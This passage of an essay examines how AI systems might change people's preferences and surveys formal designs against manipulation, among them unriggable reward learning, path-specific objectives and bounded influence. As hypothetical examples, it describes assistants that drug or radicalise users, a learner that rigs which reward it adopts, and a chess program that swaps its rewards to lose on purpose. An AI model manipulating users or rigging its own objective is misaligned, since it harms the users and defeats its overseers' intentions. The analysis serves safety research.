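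Carroll and colleagues adopt these two verdicts only for the sake of argument. They say their intuitions about the cases at least partly conflict, and they rate nudging Diana as hard to assess and leaving her alone as more or less acceptable. Perhaps she is entitled to stay on the couch. Someone who would leave both people alone can use one objective for both, so the two cases support the argument only for people whose verdicts on them differ.

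The other objection is that the model is incomplete, and that if anything else is relevant to how the system should treat Bob and Diana, the designer should add it to the description of the situation or get people to include it in their ratings. Carroll and colleagues accept that their result depends partly on what the model omits. But they doubt that designers could ever represent everything relevant, and they think a system could easily learn nearly identical numbers for situations that we would judge in opposite ways. A designer can write separate objectives for two simple cases, but a social media recommender influences people's hobbies, travel plans and politics whatever it shows them, and nobody can write a rule for each possibility in advance.

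It is less clear that the *cause* of the preference is what the model omits. In both stories a system acts on someone who doesn't want it to at the time. The stories differ more in what the person comes to want, since exercise is healthier than conspiracy theories, and in how settled the original preference was, since tiredness passes. To test whether the cause matters, we have to keep the new preference the same and vary only how the person acquired it. Ammann does this with two jazz lovers, Daniel and Elsa.

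### Bias or a missing fact

When retelling a story changes the verdict about it, everything relevant may have stayed the same, in which case a bias changed the verdict, or the retelling may have changed something relevant that the formal description leaves out. We can't tell which from the change alone, because both would produce the same pattern of answers.

We need some other reason to think the feature relevant or irrelevant. If people judged Faith's pill differently depending on whether it was red or blue, we would call that a bias, because colour doesn't matter to anything else we care about in such cases. Consent, by contrast, decides whether an operation is treatment or assault, and whether a contract binds the person who signed it. So we have good independent reason to think that how Marta's friend changed her preferences is relevant to whether he wronged her.

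These grounds don't extend to Marta's welfare, since an act can wrong someone without harming them. Anyone who thinks the cause of her preference also affects how much she gains from her bees needs another argument. That argument usually rests on intuitions about cases like hers, so it matters how far we can trust them.

### Experiments with the experience machine

Philosophers have tested the suspicion of bias mostly with Nozick's experience machine. When Weijers put Nozick's original question to first-year university students, about 84 per cent preferred to live in reality (*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, 2013). Many philosophers have treated that preference as a decisive objection to hedonism.

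De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the question by asking undergraduates to imagine learning that they had been in Nozick's machine all along and could now leave it. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that he told one group nothing about their real life, told another that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and told a third that they were a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people tend to favour whatever life they already have (status quo bias), and that the usual reaction to the machine is therefore not evidence that they value reality.

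Two later experiments asked what a stranger called Boris should do after spending half his life in an experience machine and half in reality. In Weijers's version, nearly all of Boris's most enjoyable experiences had come from the machine. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that this version makes people choose between reality and a great deal of pleasure, so those who value both might still choose the machine. He asked 81 people recruited online about a Boris who would be equally happy either way.

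| The choice | Number of people | Share choosing reality |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to enter the machine, as in Nozick's original | 79 | 84% |
| Whether to leave the machine for an unknown life | Not reported here | 54% |
| Whether to leave it for prison | 24 | 13% |
| Whether to leave it for wealth in Monaco | Not reported here | 50% |
| Where Boris should live, if the machine is more enjoyable | About 80 | 45% |
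| Where Boris should live, if both lives are equally happy | 81 | 90% |

De Brigard's evidence for bias is fairly weak on its own. Weijers points out that de Brigard never asked his students Nozick's original question, so we have to compare different groups of people, and only 24 people answered the prison version. Rowland adds that many more people stayed in the machine to avoid prison than to avoid Monaco, which suggests that they were weighing pleasure against reality and not just preferring what they already had. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* notes a different flaw in Rowland's own experiment, which didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland replies that he also asked for explanations, and only one of the 73 people who chose reality wrote that it made no difference.

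People may also have a sensible reason to stay where they are. *Experience machine experiments* reports an argument by Basil Smith that participants want to keep the relationships they already have, and that this may be rational in terms of their own good. The dispute about Marta depends on the same question. Someone who thinks existing preferences come first will say her reluctance to lose her book is an ordinary part of caring about it, while a defender of total satisfaction may call it status quo bias.

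None of these experiments tests a change in what someone values, because Nozick's machine does not change people's desires. Faith's story also complicates the charge of bias. She is already a pilot, so a bias in favour of her present circumstances would lead us to recommend the pill. If status quo bias makes us recommend the astronaut's life, it must be a bias in favour of her present *desires*.

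De Brigard's method could test for that. Researchers could ask people to imagine learning that a pill they took ten years ago made them love their work, and then ask whether they would take an antidote. If most people refused both the original pill and the antidote, we would know that they tend to side with whatever desires they have. We still wouldn't know whether they were being irrational, since wanting to keep loving something is usually part of loving it.

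Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, compared the machine with a pill that produces pleasant experiences. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29 per cent of participants accepted the machine and 53 per cent accepted the pill. This counts against a general aversion to pills, but not against the aversion Heathwood has in mind, because the pill in the study changes how people feel about their lives, whereas Faith's pill determines what she wants from hers.

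### Judgements about the true self

Other experiments bear more directly on changed preferences. Psychologists have studied when people say that a preference is or isn't "really" someone's own. In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated two studies published in 2014 by George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe. Lee and Feldman asked 803 Americans to imagine someone very different from themselves who changes in some way, and to judge how far the change reflects that person's true self.

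Participants were more likely to see the true self in morally good changes than in bad ones. Lee and Feldman measure this effect with partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in people's answers that a factor accounts for after setting aside the other factors. It was 0.20 when participants had to choose between two answers, compared with 0.39 in the original study. In the other study, liberals and conservatives each tended to see the true self in changes that fitted their own politics. This effect was much larger than in the original, at 0.35 compared with 0.04. Both effects were in the same direction as in the original research, but their sizes differed.

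Approval also influences which causes people notice. In one study in Cullen's *When do circumstances excuse?*, participants read about a sexual encounter between two men. The more prejudiced participants were much more likely to favour explanations that bypassed the men's own choices, such as stress. Cullen concludes that moral attitudes often predict people's preferred explanations far better than beliefs about how strongly circumstances affect behaviour do.

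These results weaken any argument that relies on our sense of what someone really wants when the old and new preferences also differ in value. If we feel that Diana's wish to exercise is truly hers and Bob's interest in conspiracy theories isn't, we may only be expressing our approval of exercise. We may also be quicker to look for a manipulator in Bob's history than in Diana's. If a designer asked the public which preferences are authentic, the answers would probably reflect people's moral views to a large extent, and they would vary with people's politics.

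The results threaten a theory less if it states its conditions without mentioning the true self. Whether someone drugged Marta against her will doesn't depend on what anybody thinks of beekeeping. Our approval of a preference also can't explain why we react differently to two people who share it. Mele's two philosophers, Ann and Beth, are equally devoted to their work, but brainwashers gave Beth her devotion. If it seems less her own for that reason, our opinion of hard work can't explain the difference.

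Our discomfort with calling Beth's values her own after the dean brainwashed her could come from our opinion of brainwashers. To test this, we can suppose that a lightning strike gave her the same devotion to philosophy. If we are then content to call her new values her own, our original discomfort was about what the dean did. If the discomfort remains, the cause seems to matter even when nobody is to blame for it. Reactions to the lightning case probably vary, but they would be better evidence about welfare than reactions to the dean's case.

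The psychology doesn't show that authenticity is an illusion, either. If a desire must be for something worth wanting, people are right to consult their values when they judge a change in a person, though they may be wrong to call what they find that person's true self.

### People conditioned from birth

All the people discussed so far had preferences before someone or something changed them. Ines's case is different because her parents conditioned her from infancy to love keeping their house clean. She is thirty, has never wanted to do anything else, and is happy. If the same parents had kidnapped an adult engineer and conditioned her to love cleaning, we could say that they had overridden the engineer's wish to build bridges, but Ines had no earlier wish for them to override.

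Views that object to overriding earlier preferences hardly apply to Ines. On a preference-affecting view, she has no older preference whose loss the new satisfactions fail to make up for. Initial scoring starts from the preferences her parents gave her. Mele's conditions don't cover her, just as they didn't cover the girl brought up for a domestic life. We could instead ask what Ines would have wanted without the conditioning, but the answer depends on which other upbringing we imagine, since she might have become a dentist under one and a nun under another.

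Still, Ines had wants before her parents shaped her. Babies are curious, want company and like to play, and her parents must have suppressed some of this to make her care so much about floors. We can appeal to these early wants on her behalf, even if we can't infer from them what career she would have chosen.

### Minds designed to serve

An artificial mind designed to enjoy serving people might not have even these early wants. It wouldn't exist without its design, so there is no other life in which it would have developed different preferences. The inaction baseline therefore doesn't settle this case. People disagree about whether any artificial mind can have a good or bad life, but the debate about willing servants rests on the assumption that one could.

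In *The Ethics of Robot Servitude* (2007) and *Designing People to Serve* (2012), the philosopher Steve Petersen argues that it need not be wrong to build a robot that wants to do our laundry, even if the robot is a person with the same moral standing as us. Slavery forces people to work against their will, whereas this robot does what it most wants to do. Our own basic desires came from evolution and upbringing rather than choice, and we don't think this makes satisfying them worthless.

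Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza take the other side in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020). They imagine a conscious probe designed to fly into the Sun for the sake of science and to be delighted to do so. If the probe has the moral standing of a human being, something seems badly wrong with making it so willing to die. They propose that designers give any such system a proper sense of its own worth and the freedom to explore values other than its original ones. Adam Bales goes further in *Against Willing Servitude* (2025), arguing that designing AI systems with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy.

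Petersen's comparison with evolution has some force, for the same reason that ordinary upbringing is a problem for theories that judge a desire by its history. His opponents can point out that a company selling robot servants would give them desires in order to profit from their obedience, whereas natural selection didn't give us ours for that purpose. This is a reason to distrust the company and to give the robot's contentment as little weight as Marta's thanks, but it doesn't show that a robot that loves laundry is badly off.

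The requirement of self-respect deals well with the probe but doesn't rule out most of Petersen's robots. A robot could love doing laundry and still value its own life properly, refusing to sacrifice it for the work. The requirement of freedom is stricter, but the designer also decides how curious the robot is and how easily it changes its mind, so the robot could be free to take up astronomy and still be certain to return to laundry.

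One partial check is to let many such robots try other kinds of work and see whether any leave. If some did, we would know that they were free to leave. If none did, we couldn't tell whether the designers had closed off every alternative or the robots simply loved their work. Very few parents give up their children, and we don't usually conclude that they lack the freedom to do so.

To isolate the cause, we can compare another matched pair, two robots with exactly the same love of laundry and the same habits of mind. A company designed one to have these traits, and the other developed them over years of trying different things. If only the first has grounds for complaint, the cause of its preferences matters in itself. If both lives seem equally poor, we are objecting to how little laundry has to offer, which is a judgement about what is worth wanting. Much of the unease about willing servants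 may be of the second kind, since people are less troubled by a mind designed to love mathematics, although it didn't choose its passion either.

### A trained model's endorsement of its values

Developers already give AI systems something like designed values, whether or not the systems have welfare. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution describing the character and values it wants its model Claude to have. Anthropic trains Claude on this document, and Claude tends to endorse it. Anthropic writes in the constitution that training has shaped this endorsement, so the company doesn't treat it as strong evidence that it has got things right. Anthropic also says it wants to know where Claude disagrees, and its decisions could change as a result.

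It is reasonable to treat a model's agreement and disagreement differently, because training pushes the model towards agreement, and an objection has at least persisted despite that pressure. The objection could still arise without any fault in the document. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that resent their makers, and a model may be repeating a complaint from those stories.

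Anthropic also gives endorsement a role in Claude's own character. It notes that everyone's character comes from somewhere, and hopes that Claude's actions and attitudes can be a coherent expression of who Claude is, one that Claude endorses. This resembles Frankfurt's position and faces the same objection, that whoever installs the values can install the endorsement too.

It is also unclear whether this kind of training creates preferences or replaces them. Developers first train a model to predict text, and at that stage it can continue a speech by an honest person or a swindler equally well. If the model has no preferences at that point, the later training overrides nothing, and Claude is in the same position as Petersen's robots. If it does have preferences, nobody has a reliable way to find out what they are.

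Developers can measure how much a model's approval of a constitution depends on its training. They could train copies of one model on several constitutions that disagree about important matters, then show every copy all the constitutions. If each copy preferred the one it was trained on, their preferences would be little evidence of which was best. If copies trained on different constitutions tended to favour the same one, their agreement would be more informative, although it might only reflect something in the pretraining text they shared.

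## Whether a system can avoid manipulation without a theory of legitimate change

If approval after training is weak evidence that a model has good values, then for the same reason a user's approval is weak evidence that a system has changed her for the better. Ammann concludes that designers need criteria for legitimate change. Other researchers have tried to avoid needing such criteria by building systems that have no incentive to change people. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) prefer to remove the incentive to manipulate rather than add an incentive to produce the "right" preferences, because then nobody has to specify which preferences those are.

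### Shorter plans

The simplest design is a myopic system, which counts only the immediate result of each action and so gains nothing from changes whose benefits come later. In the earlier illustration, the system drugged Marta when it planned over thirty years and left her alone when it planned over five. Carroll and colleagues add that a short horizon rules out slow influence. If it takes fifty conversations to weaken Marta's wish to write, a system trained on plans of ten conversations can never finish weakening it during training, so it can't learn that doing so would be rewarded.

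Clickbait, however, gives a higher immediate reward. Suppose a user who trusts a recommender rates an ordinary article 5 and a clickbait headline 7. One clickbait headline permanently destroys her trust, and from then on she rates ordinary articles 1 and clickbait 2. A myopic recommender chooses clickbait at every step, since 7 is more than 5 and 2 is more than 1. Its total reward over ten steps is 7 + (9 × 2) = 25, while ordinary articles would have given 50.

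Planning just two steps ahead solves the problem in this example. An ordinary article followed by clickbait earns 12, and clickbait followed by more clickbait earns 9, so the recommender starts with the ordinary article. If it replans at each step, it keeps postponing the clickbait and never shows it.

Lengthening the horizon therefore removes the incentive for clickbait but can create an incentive to drug Marta. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon reliably prevents unwanted influence. Short horizons also make systems less useful, because a tutor that considers only the next answer can't plan a course. And it is often hard to tell whether a system is myopic.

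### Holding preferences to their natural course

A designer can instead keep the long horizon and forbid the influence. Carroll and colleagues call this constrained real-time reward. The system maximises its real-time score but may use only policies for which

P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π) = P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π_noop).

This requires every possible course of the person's preferences to be exactly as likely as it would have been if the system had done nothing. The system may book Marta's dentist appointment and find her the parish records, but it may not drug her, show Bob conspiracy theories or make Derek a poet.

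The constraint also forbids most of what a friend would do for her. Recommending a novel, for example, might change what she likes to read, and the two probabilities would then differ. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues examine, the only policy that meets the constraint is to do nothing.

Requiring an exact match can even reward interference. Suppose the assistant could arrange a research trip on which Marta would probably take up hill walking. It can meet the constraint by dropping the trip, or by booking it and putting her off walking before she takes it up. Both are equally acceptable under the constraint, which applies only to her preferences at each step and not to how the assistant maintains them.

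### Learning that a system cannot steer

Some of the danger comes from how a system learns its goal. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, pointed out that a system that follows its present values while learning its future ones has a motive to manipulate the learning. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, defined two properties that would limit this.

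Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. A banker's career scores 10 on the banker's reward function, while a doctor's scores only 1 on the doctor's. If the child already knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. They call such a process *riggable*.

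A learning process is *unriggable* if the system's behaviour can't change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. Formally,

Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) e(h)

must be the same for every policy π, and the same must hold from any later point in the interaction. Here h is a complete history of actions and observations, ξ is the system's initial beliefs about its environment, and e(h) is the average of the reward functions it might learn from h, weighted by their probabilities.

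A process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts that the system can discover but not alter:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h, ξ),

where μ ranges over the environments the system might be in. What happens to the system affects the probability of R only by showing which environment is the real one. If the child knows that the parents agree, but not on what, then asking either of them just reveals a fact.

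Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be open to abuse, because unriggability concerns only averages. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program whose colour is set by a coin toss and which is rewarded if that colour wins. Before the toss, the program can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, but the program makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

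Riggable learning can also lead a system to do something that is worse by every goal it might adopt. Suppose the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, whichever career is right. A banker would then score 9 after asking her and 10 after asking the father, and a doctor would score 0 and 1, so asking the father is better by both standards. But the child still asks the mother, because her answer leads to banking and a score of 9, while the father's leads to medicine and a score of 1.

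Armstrong and colleagues show that designers can use a counterfactual to make any learning process uninfluenceable, and illustrate this with an envelope. If we tell a system to maximise the reward function someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it can only find out what the envelope contains. If we tell it to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the contents itself. If we tell it to maximise what the envelope *would have* contained in an hour had we never turned the system on, it can still write a message, but that message is not evidence of what the envelope would have contained.

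They tested this on a small grid, where a simulated agent could walk to either parent, to a pile of money (worth 10 to a banker) or to a stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor). Each move cost 0.1. The ordinary agent adopted the first answer it heard and, if it heard none, gave each career a weight of one half. The counterfactual agent treated the right career as the one the mother would name if it went straight to her. The table scores both agents by the mother's answer:

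| What the agent knows about the parents | What the ordinary agent does | Ordinary agent's score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | Visits the mother to hear what it already knows, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

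The middle row resembles a system that avoids asking Marta what she wants because the answer would make its task harder. The counterfactual agent has no such reason to avoid asking, but its success depends on the designers' decision that the mother is right, when they could have chosen the father.

Armstrong and colleagues concede that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. Designers therefore have to decide much in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent", and they become less able to correct the system later. This is a serious drawback for an assistant that serves someone for thirty years.

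Even a perfect process of this kind protects only the system's goal, not the person. An assistant could learn, without any steering, that Derek wanted to be a poet before anyone switched it on, and it would still push him into that life, which he hates.

### Ignoring the route through the person's mind

Farquhar and colleagues call part of a situation *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. They suggest political beliefs as an example. In their design, the system keeps its reward function but gets no credit for anything it achieves by way of the delicate part. In training, they score an action *a* by

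U(a, Z_ā),

the total reward the action would bring if the delicate part, Z, developed as it would have done under some default action ā. They call this a path-specific objective because it counts the effects of an action along some causal paths and leaves out the rest.

They illustrate it with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns a reward of 1, and a short route would earn 10, but a person is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. Under the path-specific objective, the designers treat the person's position as delicate and calculate the reward as if the person were still blocking the short route. Pushing the person then gains the agent nothing, so it takes the long route.

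If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent does take the short route. A system that treated preferences the same way would not drug Marta to make her easier to please, but if her friend drugged her, it would help her keep bees. That seems reasonable for an assistant, and it avoids the lock-in in which the system would keep pressing her to finish the book.

The designer still has to choose the default. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to simulate what would happen under some trustworthy policy. If that isn't possible, the designer can use a rule for how the delicate part tends to develop or hold it fixed at its present value. They also note that experiments can't generally measure these path-specific effects over more than one step, so the designer needs a good simulation or further assumptions about cause and effect.

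The design removes the incentive to use people's minds as a means, but the system can still change them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues show this with simulated recommenders, ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever they saw. The simulation regularly replaced the worst-performing recommenders with copies of the best, which favoured recommenders that made users more predictable. In 100 runs, all three ways of setting the default slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. A good recommender keeps showing people what they like, which in this simulation made them like it more, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

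The method is therefore safe only if people's preferences are *stable*, meaning they are unlikely to go badly wrong unless something is trying to change them. Farquhar and colleagues think this may hold for political views, since most people already live among competing attempts to persuade them. But they also describe a user who happens to be most interested in the articles that would radicalise him. A recommender with no incentive to radicalise him would still do so, just by giving him what interests him.

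### A veto for every set of preferences

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal permits influence if nobody the person could become would object to it. They write

EU_θ(π) = E_π[Σₜ R(θ; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)]

for the total reward that policy π is expected to earn by one fixed set of preferences, θ. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ.

The system's behaviour must be at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences that the person could reach under some policy. If several policies pass this test, the system chooses a Pareto-efficient one, meaning that no other passing policy is better by one set of preferences and at least as good by all the rest.

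The rule would allow treatment for the smoker who wants to lose her craving, because she favours it both before and after. Like initial scoring, the rule does not require comparing units of reward before and after a change.

With the earlier numbers, we can apply the rule to three steps of Bob's case:

| Steps in which the system influences Bob | Total by his original preferences | Total by his induced preferences | Passes? |
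|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | −300 | Yes |
| One | −80 | −100 | No |
| Two | −190 | 100 | No |
| Three | −300 | 300 | No |

By his original preferences, each step of influence replaces a gain of 10 with a loss of 100, so it lowers the total by 110. Any policy with any chance of influencing him, even once, falls below 30 and fails. Inaction is the worst policy by the conspiracy theorist's preferences, and it passes only because the rule compares it with itself.

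Diana's numbers are the same, so the rule forbids her AI trainer from ever nudging her to get off the sofa. In Marta's case, the rule forbids giving her the drug and, once she loves her bees, also forbids giving her the antidote.

The rule becomes stricter as systems become more persuasive, and it would forbid almost every action by a system that could make a person want almost anything. This is because Θ contains every condition the person could reach, including those that only outrageous manipulation would produce. If an assistant *could* talk Marta into hating libraries, the rule forbids it from helping her in the archive today, even though she will never come to hate them.

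In other cases the rule is too permissive. Suppose showing ordinary articles counts as doing nothing. Over ten steps, clickbait scores 70 and ordinary articles 50 by the preferences a user has while trusting, and 20 and 10 by the preferences she has once disillusioned. Clickbait passes because it scores higher on both, but if each step is judged by the preferences she has at the time, she gets 25 from clickbait and 50 from ordinary articles. The loss comes from her becoming disillusioned, and the rule misses it because it applies one set of preferences at a time to the whole history. Letting people rate changes in their preferences directly might fix this case, but it would also give them more grounds for a veto.

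### What doing nothing means

Most of these designs compare a system's behaviour with inaction or some other default. In a laboratory, inaction can be a button that the system doesn't press. It is harder to define for an assistant that Marta has used every day for five years to answer letters, plan her week and talk over her chapters. "Doing nothing" might mean any of the following:

- The assistant doesn't reply today, which would worry her and leave her letters unanswered.
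- It carries out her instructions but offers no suggestions.
- Nobody ever gave her an assistant, so she spent those five years relying on her friend.
- She uses a rival company's assistant.

These give different answers about how much the assistant has changed her. If the rival would have drawn her into online gambling, even a good deal of manipulation is better than "inaction". Random recommendations are a common substitute in simulations, but Farquhar and colleagues found they also change preferences.

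The baseline's starting date matters too. Suppose again that each conversation weakens Marta's wish to write by 1 per cent. If the designer resets the baseline before each conversation, the assistant never appears to have weakened her wish by more than 1 per cent, whereas the whole loss counts if the baseline goes back to the first conversation. Carroll and colleagues defend inaction as a tool for analysis, and say that designers should be especially cautious about influence where inaction is especially hard to define.

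Even a well-defined baseline may include someone else's manipulation. Suppose that Marta's assistant sees her friend's message to the drug's supplier on the morning he plans to put the drug in her coffee. If the assistant does nothing, Marta will come to love bees, so that is the natural course of her preferences. A warning would change that course, so constrained real-time scoring forbids it. Unambiguous desirability also forbids it, because the beekeeper she would otherwise become would consider a life spent on the book worse.

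A designer could add an exception for warnings about drugs, and everyone would approve. But the exception depends on judging this way of acquiring a preference illegitimate, which the rules were supposed to avoid. An exception for Ines's upbringing or an advertiser's campaign would require the same kind of judgement, and fewer people would agree on it.

### Systems that are meant to change people

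Carroll and colleagues observe that beneficial influence may be the main reason to build an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. Suppose parents get an AI tutor for a boy who hates reading. Under the constraint on natural development, the tutor may improve his spelling but must leave him hating reading as much as he would have without it. Under unambiguous desirability, his present dislike of the lessons is enough to rule them out. These rules forbid the part of teaching that parents and teachers often care about most, whether it is done well or badly.

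The case that some standard is unavoidable rests on the designs above as well as on schools and clinics. In each design, someone has to decide which parent's answer is authoritative, which parts of the mind are delicate, or what counts as doing nothing. Gorman and Armstrong trace such judgements to assumptions so obvious that nobody thinks to state them, for example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. They suggest that programmers may build such assumptions into a system without noticing, when they label data or correct "obvious" errors.

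Designers may not need a complete theory of legitimate change. Stuart Armstrong argues in *How much can value learning be disentangled* that there is no boundary between manipulation and explanation, but that explanation still differs from *extreme* manipulation. Banning certain practices may therefore help, especially if a system has limited abilities. He adds that the closer an AI's values are to ours, the less it will need to manipulate us.

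The claim about the boundary is plausible. If we defined explanation as whatever leaves people with a better understanding of their situation, the definition could also cover manipulation. An assistant could tell Marta, accurately and in a well-chosen order, how few people read village histories, how many historians die with their books unfinished and how much beekeepers enjoy their work. She would understand her situation better after every sentence, and by the end she might have given up the book.

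Armstrong's suggestion about shared values is less reassuring. Marta's friend presumably agreed with her about nearly everything, yet he drugged her because he cared about her and disagreed with her about one thing. A system also has to learn our values before it can share them, and it may manipulate us while it learns.

Banning the extremes is more promising, since a rule against secretly drugging people needs no theory of the good life. Carroll and colleagues are similarly cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a unified theory of how to treat someone who is changing. But people do this by relying on many shared judgements about particular cases, and designers who rely on those judgements are using a standard even if they can't state it as a formula. A list of prohibitions and a strong bias towards leaving people as they are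 may be enough for a calendar assistant, but a tutor or a therapist needs a view of what counts as improvement.

### Constructive Alignment and the missing tests

*Constructive Alignment*, which Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran presented at a workshop in January 2026, starts from the premise that AI systems will influence preferences whatever designers do. It proposes that a system should try to improve people's well-being within five limits:

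- **Inner coherence:** the system shouldn't set someone's short-term wants, goals, commitments and values against one another.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the person should not regret the course of events when looking back from the end.
- **Bounded influence:** preferences should not move too far or too fast from a chosen baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity:** factual errors that shape the person's preferences should not grow.
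- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less certain the system is about what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Marta's drug meets several of these limits. By the spring her desires fit together, she endorses what happened, and she believes nothing false. The limit most likely to stop her friend is bounded influence, which requires

Σₜ Δₜ ≤ B and Δₜ ≤ δ_max for every t.

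Δₜ is the distance at time t between the preferences expected under the system's policy and those expected under the baseline, B is the total allowance, and δ_max is the most the system may shift someone's preferences at any one time. A drug that replaces an ambition overnight would exceed any reasonable δ_max. The total allowance, measured from the first conversation, would also rule out the machine that shifts preferences by 1 per cent at a time.

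The limit restricts the size of a change whether or not the change is good, so it would stop a therapist from curing a patient's crippling fear in one afternoon. If the designer represents preferences as numbers, Δₜ compares two averages and, like unriggability, misses changes that cancel out on average. Δₜ might therefore show no influence from a system that was equally likely to make Marta adore bees or loathe them.

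Kanwal and Tran accept that designers must commit to a normative view about which changes count as improvements. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's present course already reflects discrimination, addiction or violence. They call their formal model a sketch, leave the distance measure, the allowances and the baseline open, and haven't tested the model.

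The other proposals have had only modest tests. Armstrong and colleagues used their grid, Farquhar and colleagues used simulated ice cream and simulated users, and Carroll and colleagues worked through small invented examples. The penalty on preference shifts that Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tried in 2022 did well, but that test also used simulated users. None of these experiments shows how the designs would affect real people.

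Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to an ordinary assistant, a constrained one or none, and ask them over a year what they wanted from their lives. They would learn which design changed people least, but to say which was best they would need a way to score the changes. In the ice-cream example, Farquhar and colleagues could check their agent against a correct score, because everyone agrees that it shouldn't push people into rivers. They gave no such score for the recommender, explaining that they don't really understand what desirable behaviour towards users' preferences would be.
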